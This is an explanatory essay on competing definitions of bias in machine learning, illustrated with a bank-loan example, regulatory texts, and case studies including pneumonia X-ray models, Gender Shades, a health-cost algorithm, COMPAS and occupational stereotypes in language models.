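The facts of the case also don't settle whether the accuracy condition is met. The bank treats applicants with equal records equally, but a record may predict repayment less well in group B. The paper defines accuracy by the distance between a prediction and reality, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose the algorithm gives every member of B an 80 percent chance of repaying and everyone else 90 percent, and exactly these shares repay. Both forecasts are correct on average. But if each forecast is compared with the person's actual outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0, the average squared error is 0.16 for B and 0.09 for the others. By this measure the algorithm is less accurate for B, only because B's outcomes are less certain.

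The other conditions therefore matter. The second depends on history that the case doesn't include. According to the paper, even libertarians can regard an inequality as unjust if it grew out of slavery, violent intimidation or laws that kept people out of the market. The third depends on whether the bank has shirked a responsibility. A doctor has an undisputed duty to give every patient an acceptable standard of care, but it is less clear that a bank has a duty to make up for discrimination by schools and employers. Under the paper's reasoning, a regulator probably shouldn't attribute bias to this algorithm. This conclusion is an inference by analogy with the clinic, and it would change if the bank had itself helped to keep group B poor.

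A defender of the social definition could reply that the bank also exercises power, since it refuses loans to people who might reasonably object to bearing the burden of discrimination they suffered. It is unclear why critics need a justification that everyone could accept and the bank does not. Under the paper's rule, the least demanding reasonable theory prevails, which in practice favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement. Many philosophers also reject the public justification requirement itself. If their disagreement is reasonable, demanding that regulators follow the requirement would itself seem to lack a justification that everyone could accept.

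Defenders of the social definition also don't have to be egalitarians. They can object to Bank Loan because employers and landlords wronged the members of B, without holding that all inequality is bad. This is a strong reply to the claim that the social definition presupposes egalitarianism, but a weaker reply to the point about Taylor Swift, because it doesn't show that the bank has done anything wrong.

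Here the defender can use Blodgett and colleagues' advice and Stinson's distinction between where a bias enters and who is responsible for it. A regulator could report that the bank's approvals reproduce the effects of discrimination in schools, housing and work. That report would combine a factual claim about causes with a judgement few people would dispute, that the discrimination was wrong. People with different theories of justice could still disagree about whether the bank should lend at a loss or the government should guarantee the loans. Calling the approvals "biased" mixes the finding with a demand for action, so in a case like this the regulator would do better to state each separately.

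## Can one definition cover both kinds of bias?

In the Bank Loan case, one side compares the algorithm's predictions with what borrowers repay, while the other compares its decisions with how group B would fare if nobody had discriminated against it. Several philosophers have proposed definitions of bias broad enough for both comparisons. In the simplest, bias is deviation from a standard, and whoever uses the word has to specify which standard they mean.

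### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, describe an older and more neutral sense of "bias", in which it means deviation from a standard. An estimate can deviate from the true figure for a population, a judgement from a moral norm, and a decision from the law, so there are statistical, moral and legal biases. Something can be biased by one standard but not by another. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased because they deviate from the make-up of the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and why the imbalance exists. Danks and London consider the shortage of women engineers more suspicious, because employers have a history of discriminating against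 women.

They list five sources of such deviations.

| Source | How the deviation arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data differ from the population, or from a morally justifiable pattern | A self-driving car for the whole US learns only from Pittsburgh's roads |
| Algorithmic focus | The model uses information it should not use, or ignores information it should | A model receives a legally protected trait as an input |
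| Algorithmic processing | The procedure itself is not neutral | A method plays down unusual cases to avoid learning noise |
| Transfer context | People use the system outside its intended setting | A car built for the US drives in Britain |
| Interpretation | The user misreads the output | An analyst takes a statistical association for a cause |

Whether a failure counts as a problem of training data or of transfer context depends on what the developer intended. The American car's trouble on British roads comes from its training data if the developer meant it for the whole world, but if the developer meant it only for the US, whoever took it to Britain is at fault. A company could shift blame to its customers by describing the intended use narrowly, so a regulator should examine that description as well as the data.

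Many processing biases are deliberate and useful. Danks and London mention a proposed control that would stop autonomous weapons from firing at enemies near a protected historical site. The control would make the weapon deviate from what a neutral algorithm would do, in order to conform to a moral norm.

They make a similar case for skewing training data on purpose. A system that allocates healthcare affects the future health of the population, so training it on current practice could preserve an injustice. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients from group A and 500 equally ill patients from group B, and its doctors referred 300 patients from A and 150 from B to a specialist. A model trained on these records would refer 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B. The developer could give each referred patient from B a weight of 2 and each of the other 350 a weight of 4/7. The weighted records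 would then show 300 referrals and 200 refusals for B, and the model would refer 60 percent of both groups. The model would be biased as a predictor of the doctors' decisions but unbiased by the standard that equally ill patients deserve equal care.

This works because the label records a decision that the hospital wants to change. If the label recorded whether a patient had cancer, the same weighting would make the model overestimate the rate of cancer in B by a factor of two, and healthy people would undergo needless biopsies. Danks and London discuss only the allocation of care, and their argument doesn't extend to labels that record facts.

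Sometimes no model can satisfy every standard. If a protected trait helps predict an outcome, a model that uses it may break the law, but ignoring it makes the predictions worse. Danks and London say that it is unclear what "unbiased" means in such cases.

### Which standards count?

Waters and Honenberger (2025) object in *AI biases as asymmetries* (*Frontiers in Big Data*) that this definition is too broad. A burglary deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and an athlete's performance in a failed try-out deviates from the team's standard, but nobody would call either biased.

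The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias more narrowly in *Bias* (2022). He holds that bias, in the critical sense of the word, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, explains that "genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical, and gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a black woman. The driver systematically violates a genuine moral norm against discrimination. By contrast, the small number of women in aerospace engineering departs from a genuine norm only if something obliges a profession to mirror the population.

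Kelly's account helps explain why opponents so often accuse each other of bias, since each side judges by the norms it believes are genuine. Critics of the Bank Loan algorithm think a bank has a duty not to pass on the effects of discrimination, while its defenders think a bank's duty is to predict repayment correctly.

A learner with misleading evidence is a harder case. The ideal learner in the example of cows and camels made the best predictions its training pictures supported, but still misclassified every cow on sand. Kelly counts accuracy among the norms, so the learner would be biased. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people who fit their beliefs to misleading evidence, such as those who once believed that the sun went round the earth, are mistaken but not biased. By this reasoning, the same is true of the ideal learner, and the spurious-factor definition wrongly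 counts one of its own standard examples as bias.

The reply is persuasive about people, because calling someone biased usually implies that they reasoned badly, but it is weaker for a model, which nobody needs to blame. Kelly also argues, in the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their own thinking works perfectly. If he is right, a flawless training procedure could produce a biased model from a skewed sample, or from an accurate record of an unjust society.

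### Can a bias be good?

Kelly also recognises a non-pejorative sense of "bias", as when a bent coin is called biased. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) compares his account with one that treats such neutral cases as central. Johnson and Louise Antony defend this functional account, in which biases are assumptions that fill gaps in the evidence. Evidence is always compatible with more than one conclusion, so anyone who draws a conclusion needs something besides the evidence to choose between them.

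Johnson's main example comes from vision. A shaded circle could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or a flat drawing. People see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right on land, where light comes from the sun, but it fails for a drawing and would mislead a deep-sea creature if its light came from below. Antony (2022), in *The Constructive Role of Bias in Human Life*, likewise starts from a dictionary sense of "bias" as a tendency or inclination, and points out that this sense is not normative.

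In machine learning, engineers call a bias in this sense an inductive bias. In the earlier example of stars and moons, position and shape both fitted the training images, and the network's bias led it to classify by position. A preference for shape would also have been a bias. The functional account therefore explains how a shortcut is possible, but not what is wrong with it. Johnson accepts that the account needs a further theory to separate bad biases from good ones, and suggests that Kelly's norms could do this.

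The functional account is useful because it can identify the same bias in very different mechanisms. Johnson imagines a woman called Mary applying to several mathematics programmes. The first evaluator openly believes that women are worse at abstract thought. The second believes in equality but still finds Mary somehow less suitable. The third is a computer program trained on the records of successful students, most of them men. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, but arguing against sexist beliefs could directly change only the first evaluator's judgement.

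A fourth evaluator looks only at test scores and avoids information about gender. Johnson suggests that this evaluator's method may still be biased against women if unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and why the method excludes them. That judgment applies the social definition to a person. But someone who thinks the scores are a fair basis for admission could accept the explanation and still deny that the evaluator is biased. The functional account doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what the evaluator owes to applicants who had less help.

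Kelly answers Johnson in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), arguing that many typical biases are not best understood as ways of filling gaps left by the evidence. For example, a judge who acquits a friend despite conclusive evidence of guilt is biased, even though the evidence left no gap to fill.

Both accounts need "bias" to have a neutral sense, an idea that Berker (2025) challenges in *Comments on Kelly*. Kelly uses his non-pejorative sense to deal with counterexamples and to answer sceptics who doubt that we know anything about the external world. Berker argues that it fails at both, and that we should be suspicious of the idea of such a sense. Kelly replies that some neutral uses of "bias" are correct.

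Technical usage supports Kelly, since statisticians and engineers have used "bias" neutrally for decades and understand one another. Berker's suspicion applies more to how the public hears the word. If an auditor reports that a hiring model is "biased", meaning only that the people it selects differ from the general population, most readers will take this as an accusation. To convey the neutral meaning, the auditor would do better to write "differs from" and name the population.

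### Bias as broken symmetry

Kelly's account also faces the opposite problem, because some systematic failures are not biases. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, even though the defender is at fault under the rules. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so he is incompetent but not biased.

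Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, a sharper version of an everyday concept that may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also observes that typical biases involve treating like cases differently, which breaks a symmetry. This would explain the intuition about the referee, who favours neither team.

Waters and Honenberger use this observation to define bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". By this definition, many biases are harmless or necessary. For example, hospital data that show more prostate cancer among men than among women are asymmetrical because they reflect a real difference. Waters and Honenberger argue that when a bias is unacceptable, it is almost always for at least one of three reasons: it makes a representation less accurate, distributes resources unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning. A bias with one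 of these faults can still be acceptable if other benefits of the system outweigh it.

Both kinds of bias in this dispute can be written as broken symmetries. Let T be the change that moves an animal from grass to sand and leaves everything else in the picture x alone. A model f that ignores the background satisfies

f(T(x)) = f(x)

and a model that relies on it does not. For the bank's critics, the relevant symmetry is between groups:

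P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

where A is the majority. The bank's defenders prefer a symmetry like the first, in which changing an applicant's group without changing the credit record makes no difference.

These standards can conflict. Suppose that 70 percent of applicants from A and 40 percent from B have strong credit records, and the bank approves exactly those applicants. Applicants with equal records receive equal treatment, but the approval rates are 70 and 40 percent. If the bank also approved half of the applicants from B with weak records, both rates would be 70 percent, but applicants with equal records would no longer receive equal treatment. The bank can satisfy both standards only if it approves strong and weak records at the same rate, in which case the records don't affect its decisions. Which standard to use therefore depends on when two applicants count as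 alike. The defenders would say that they are alike when their records match, and the critics could say that they are alike when their records would have matched without discrimination.

### The standard behind each definition

The spurious-factor definition and the social definition are both special cases of deviation from a standard.

| | Spurious-factor definition | Social definition |
|---|---|---|
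| Standard | The factor's link to the outcome in the target population | How a model would treat or portray people if it did not carry over prejudice or injustice |
| Deviation | The model relies on the factor more than that link justifies | The model's predictions reproduce the prejudice or injustice |
| Source of the deviation | Skewed training data | Social practices, which even accurate data can record |
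| Verdict on Bank Loan, if the data are representative | Unbiased | Biased |

The spurious-factor definition specifies a source of bias as well as a statistical standard, so it covers fewer cases than the standard alone. If a hospital buys a model trained on a representative sample of another hospital's patients, the model may rely on a link that fails among its new patients. Its predictions would then deviate from the statistical standard, but Danks and London would attribute the deviation to the model's transfer to a new hospital. The deviation would meet the spurious-factor definition only if the buyer's patients had been part of the target population from the start.

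The table also depends on "spurious" meaning a link that fails in the target population. Bell and Wang found that some researchers call a factor spurious because using it does harm. If the word is used that way, the standard is partly moral, and a model can be biased under both definitions for the same reason.

The social definition's standard is usually harder to measure. A developer can estimate a link in the target population by collecting a better sample, but more records from the hostile sales office described earlier would not show how women perform in a friendly one.

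### Does the general definition settle anything?

These definitions largely move the dispute from the word "bias" to the choice of standard. Every model deviates from some standard, and even a bank that prefers reliable borrowers deviates from the standard that everyone should get a loan. Danks and London call the accusation that an algorithm is biased "uninformative" on its own, because it leaves out which norm the algorithm deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable.

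Kelly avoids trivial standards by requiring a genuine norm, but people must then agree on which norms are genuine before they can agree on what is biased. The symmetry definition leaves the same question open with the words "contextually relevant". In their table of cases, Waters and Honenberger accept a language model that associates "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female", and reject one that does the same with "doctor". Both models break the same symmetry. The verdicts differ because of a fact about anatomy and a judgement about fairness, neither of which is part of the definition.

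Naming the standard still removes the part of the dispute that is only about words. In the example with strong and weak records, both sides can accept that the bank's rule treats equal records equally and that the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. They can then argue about whether the bank has a duty to close the gap or, in terms of the public justification argument, whether a regulator may impose a standard that reasonable people reject. It also makes it harder to present a repair for one fault as a repair for another. A more representative sample of applicants would correct a skewed link between income and repayment but could leave the 30-point gap unchanged.

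### How official texts choose a standard

Special Publication 1270, published in 2022 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts bias in AI into three categories instead of choosing a single standard. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others, even if nobody intends this. Statistical and computational bias comes from technical faults, such as a sample that doesn't represent the population. Human bias consists of systematic errors in people's thinking, as when a nurse trusts a program's diagnosis too readily.

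Systemic bias roughly matches the social definition, and statistical and computational bias includes the spurious-factor definition. Human bias is a cause of both and also includes users' mistakes, which Danks and London would class as interpretation bias. The categories describe where bias comes from more than what is wrong with it, so more than one can apply to a single prediction. NIST also accepts a neutral sense of the word. Waters and Honenberger quote its publication as saying that "bias is not always a negative phenomenon".

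The European Union's AI Act defines the biases it covers by their likely consequences. Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. An example would be a model that directs police patrols and then learns from the arrests they make. Companies must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

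The Act also applies a statistical standard. Under a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, data should be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. A provider whose data perfectly represent a bank's applicants would meet that standard but still have to look for discriminatory effects. However, the article's test of discrimination comes from other EU laws, so the article would not settle the Bank Loan case by itself.

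A developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity to test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Its recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The amendment permits these checks but does not require them, according to Orrick's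 *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The same law postponed the duties in Article 10. For high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick, if a system for a listed use is already on the market when the duties begin, they will apply to it only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using a credit model that came onto the market in November 2027, even if the provider never examined the data for bias, though laws against discrimination would still apply to the bank's decisions.

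## Which cases does each definition include or exclude?

The five documented cases below show how far the definitions differ in practice. They are judged by the spurious-factor definition, the social definition and the wider statistical definition, which covers any systematic mismatch between a model or its data and the world as it is, including higher error rates for one group. Most of the systems date from before 2020, and their makers have since changed or withdrawn some of them.

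### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and on X-rays from a hospital system in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana ones. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

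The study measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

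A network can do better on a mixture of two datasets than on either one alone because it can rank some pairs of patients by where their images came from. In roughly 73 percent of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

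That result shows that the hospital was a useful clue, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 percent of the patients in every set, but they varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
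|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the same two institutions, but they did no better on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that they relied on which hospital an image came from. It is less certain how much this lowered their performance in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia.

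In this study, technicians placed a metal token on the patient to mark left or right. The heatmap that highlighted the token came from a network trained to identify the hospital, which was separate from the pneumonia model. People often get this slightly wrong when they retell the study. Bell and Wang, for example, describe a pneumonia model that learned to detect the token. The hospital network recognised 99.95 percent of the NIH images, and it could identify the source even without the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95 percent certainty, so cropping out the tokens would have left the spurious factor in place.

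The pneumonia networks are biased under the spurious-factor definition because they used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and the two were linked because of how the researchers had pooled the data. The networks are therefore also biased under the wider statistical definition. They are not biased under the social definition, because nothing in the study suggests that prejudice caused the differences between the hospitals.

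Zech and colleagues also describe a harder case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with this condition. A model that detects the tube might do well on any hospital's records, yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. The tube is a reliable clue if the target population is all X-rays on file, but a spurious factor if that population is patients who still need a diagnosis.

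### Face analysis that failed darker-skinned women

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined the skin types. The table shows the error rates.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
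|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European photographs tended to be sharper, so image quality could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where members of parliament had many skin types and their photographs were consistent. In that group, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and none of the other members.

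The usual explanation, that the companies trained their models on too few darker-skinned women, is plausible, but the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred a shortage partly from two public collections that researchers used for testing, in which 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin.

A shortage of training data from one group can raise errors without any spurious factor. Suppose a model separates women from men by a single facial measurement. In group A, women measure 4 to 6 and men 6 to 8, while in group B, women measure 5 to 7 and men 7 to 9, with people spread evenly over each range. If 95 percent of the training faces come from A, the best single cut-off is 6. It classifies everyone in A and all the men in B correctly, but labels half the women in B as men. The measurement is a genuine clue in both groups, but the model has fitted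 the larger one. A more flexible model could learn a separate cut-off for B if it had enough faces from B.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, later looked for a specific factor behind the gap. They altered the skin tone in photographs and concluded that skin type was not the cause. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. They found that lip and eye makeup strongly predicted the label "female". Makeup is a good candidate for a spurious factor, since customs differ between countries and many women wear none, but this finding does not show that it caused the gap.

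Evidence from face recognition, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, is also only suggestive. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) compared groups of women and men with equal shares of makeup, after equalising how much of each image the face filled. In a collection of photographs of Asian celebrities, women's still failed to match more often than men's, but the gap narrowed.

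The three services were biased under the wider statistical definition, because their errors fell systematically on one group. The evidence doesn't establish bias under the spurious-factor definition. They were probably biased under the social definition, assuming developers had paid less attention to darker-skinned women when they collected and tested their data. Buolamwini and Gebru mention similar neglect in cameras, whose default settings often expose lighter skin better.

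The 2018 figures no longer describe these products. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the first audit. A second audit in August 2018 used the same photographs and found that the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender labels.

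### A health programme that predicted spending

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues reported in the journal Science on a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the program predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, without using race as an input.

The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent were automatically considered for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the threshold. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, the figure would have been 46.5 percent.

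The gap arose because the program was trained to predict costs, and low spending was treated as a sign of good health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and it correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients.

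Changing what the model predicted helped, but a more representative sample would not have, because it would have contained the same gap in spending. The researchers trained new models on the same patients, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent when a model predicted total costs and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the disparity by 84 percent.

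The case fits the spurious-factor definition only if the definition is stretched. Past spending does predict future spending, so nothing was spurious for the program's formal task. For the task the hospitals cared about, one can say that costs measured illness badly, which skewed the training data and made past spending partly spurious. But it is more direct to say that the developers chose the wrong target.

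Under the wider statistical definition, whether the program was biased depends on what it was meant to predict. It was roughly unbiased as a predictor of spending but biased as a predictor of illness. Under the social definition, it was biased with either target, as in the Bank Loan case, because it gave Black patients less care as a result of their unequal access to care.

### Predicting re-arrest

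COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Some US judges consult it when deciding on bail or a sentence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with police records for the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

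Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Researchers call a score calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS satisfies criteria like calibration, and that these may be incompatible with equal error rates.

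The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tool gives one of two labels to 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, police re-arrest 60 percent of those labelled "high risk" and 10 percent of those labelled "low risk", so the labels are calibrated. But police re-arrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, so the base rates differ. Only one split between "high risk" and "low risk" in each group fits these figures.

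| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| New arrests among them | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 20 | 80 |
| New arrests among them | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| False positive rate: labelled high risk among people with no new arrest | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False negative rate: labelled low risk among people with a new arrest | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

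The label means the same in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than six times as likely to be wrongly labeled high risk. Suppose the developer changes the tool so that both error rates are 20 percent in both groups. The tool then labels 40 people in A correctly as high risk and 10 wrongly, so the label is right 80 percent of the time. In B it labels 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so the label is right half the time. A judge who knew this would have good reason to read the same label differently for the two groups.

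A formula shows why no adjustment can avoid the conflict. Let p be the base rate, v the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and m the false negative rate. Then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.96, or 64 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60, or 10 percent, for group B. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. A calibrated tool can have equal error rates across groups only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect.

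Equal error rates are also an unreliable sign of fair treatment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing a model on the people it scores can miss unfairness in how those people were selected. Suppose police arrested 50 more people from group A who posed no risk, and the tool labelled them all "low risk". The group's false positive rate would fall from 64 to 32 percent, although the police had treated the group worse.

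Policing also affects the labels. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not of re-arrest. The paper describes this as social bias, because more records from the same police forces would not correct it. It is also a measurement error, as in the earlier example of two districts, and so a statistical bias if the target is crime. Nobody knows how large this error is because, as the paper points out, reliable data exist only on who is arrested.

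Their more striking claims have weaker support. They report that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent, with other characteristics held equal. But their variables don't include the number of earlier offences, so the estimate may include the effect of criminal records. They also conclude that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data, but they base this on their own regression, which appears to predict COMPAS scores instead of new arrests. One of their corrected models equalised its predictions by giving the same label to about 98 percent of people in both groups, which would be of little use to a judge.

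Whether COMPAS is statistically biased therefore depends on the target. If the target is re-arrest, the fact that the ratings mean roughly the same thing across racial groups is evidence against bias. If it is crime, the scores are biased to the extent that arrests misrepresent crime. In that case, they would also be biased under the spurious-factor definition if the program relied on something like living in a heavily policed area, which raises the chance of arrest more than the chance of offending. Under the social definition, COMPAS is biased with either target because it passes on the effects of unequal policing and of the inequalities that lead some people to crime.

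None of the three definitions covers every objection to the program. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to detain people for crimes they had not yet committed, even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. An objection to such detention applies to defendants of every race.

### Occupations and sex

Language and image models learn to associate certain jobs with men or women. Buolamwini and Gebru describe a program based on Word2Vec, an early system that represented words as lists of numbers. The program completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with "homemaker". Such associations can match real employment figures, exaggerate them or lag behind them, and the definitions treat these cases differently.

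In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Narayanan and a colleague measured how strongly a similar system associated 50 occupations with women. The associations had a correlation of 0.90 with each occupation's share of women in US statistics. This shows that the system ranked the occupations almost correctly, but not that it got the size of the differences right. A model that doubled every occupation's distance from an even split, turning 60 percent women into 70 percent and 30 percent into 10 percent, would still correlate perfectly with the true figures.

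Other models exaggerate existing social differences. In 2023 Bloomberg generated thousands of pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in about 3 percent of the pictures of judges, although about 34 percent of US judges were women. In the same year, Hadas Kotek and two colleagues gave four language models ambiguous sentences about people in various jobs. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the occupation that fitted the stereotype for a person's sex, and their choices matched popular beliefs about jobs more closely than official statistics.

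A model can lag behind current conditions because it learns from old text. Suppose the share of women in a profession rose steadily from 20 to 50 percent over 30 years, and a model learned equally from each year's text. It would associate the profession with women about 35 percent of the time, which matches the average for the period but is 15 points below the current share.

A model that matches current figures is unbiased under the spurious-factor and statistical definitions. It may be biased under the social definition if the figures reflect discrimination, or if repeating them discourages women from entering a profession. A model that exaggerates those figures is statistically biased. It also meets the spurious-factor definition if it learned the exaggeration from unrepresentative pictures, but not if the pictures were representative and the generator tends to produce the most typical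 image. A model that lags behind current figures meets the spurious-factor definition more easily, because old text is skewed relative to the present and the model relies on a link that has weakened.

These verdicts assume that real employment is the right comparison. That makes sense for a program that guesses a worker's sex, but less sense for one that illustrates a children's book, where the publisher may want as many female judges as male ones. The direction of the errors can also differ between older and newer models. In the résumé tests in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a language model from 2023 slightly favoured men, while most later ones slightly favoured women.

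### How US law sorts the cases

US discrimination law uses two main concepts. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others, without sufficient justification. If a US school board assigned places by surname, as the Toronto boards did, that could be disparate impact.

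Accuracy is a poor defence against a claim of disparate treatment. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a Los Angeles employer that made women pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct, but the court held that the policy broke Title VII, the employment discrimination law, because it treated each woman according to the average for her sex. A hiring model that lowered women's scores because of their sex could break the same law even if the scores predicted performance correctly.

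A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. Suppose screening software accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The applicants first show that the software causes this disparity. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, an acceptance rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is evidence of an adverse impact, and the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. The employer can reply that the software is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its needs.

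These rules do not match the distinction between the spurious-factor and social definitions. The pneumonia networks relied on a spurious factor, but their errors gave no protected group a legal claim. The same is true of some faults in hiring software. Narayanan describes a video-interview tool, Retorio, that scored the same candidate much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An employer can use such a worthless clue without breaking discrimination law, unless bookshelves are less common among some protected group.

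The face analysis services could lead to a disparate-impact claim if, for example, an employer used them to check applicants' identities. Such a claim could be hard to prove because the errors fell mainly on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on lawsuits that Black women lost because they could prove discrimination against neither women in general nor Black people in general. Buolamwini and Gebru's separate figures for the four groups are the kind of evidence that would show such a combined disadvantage.

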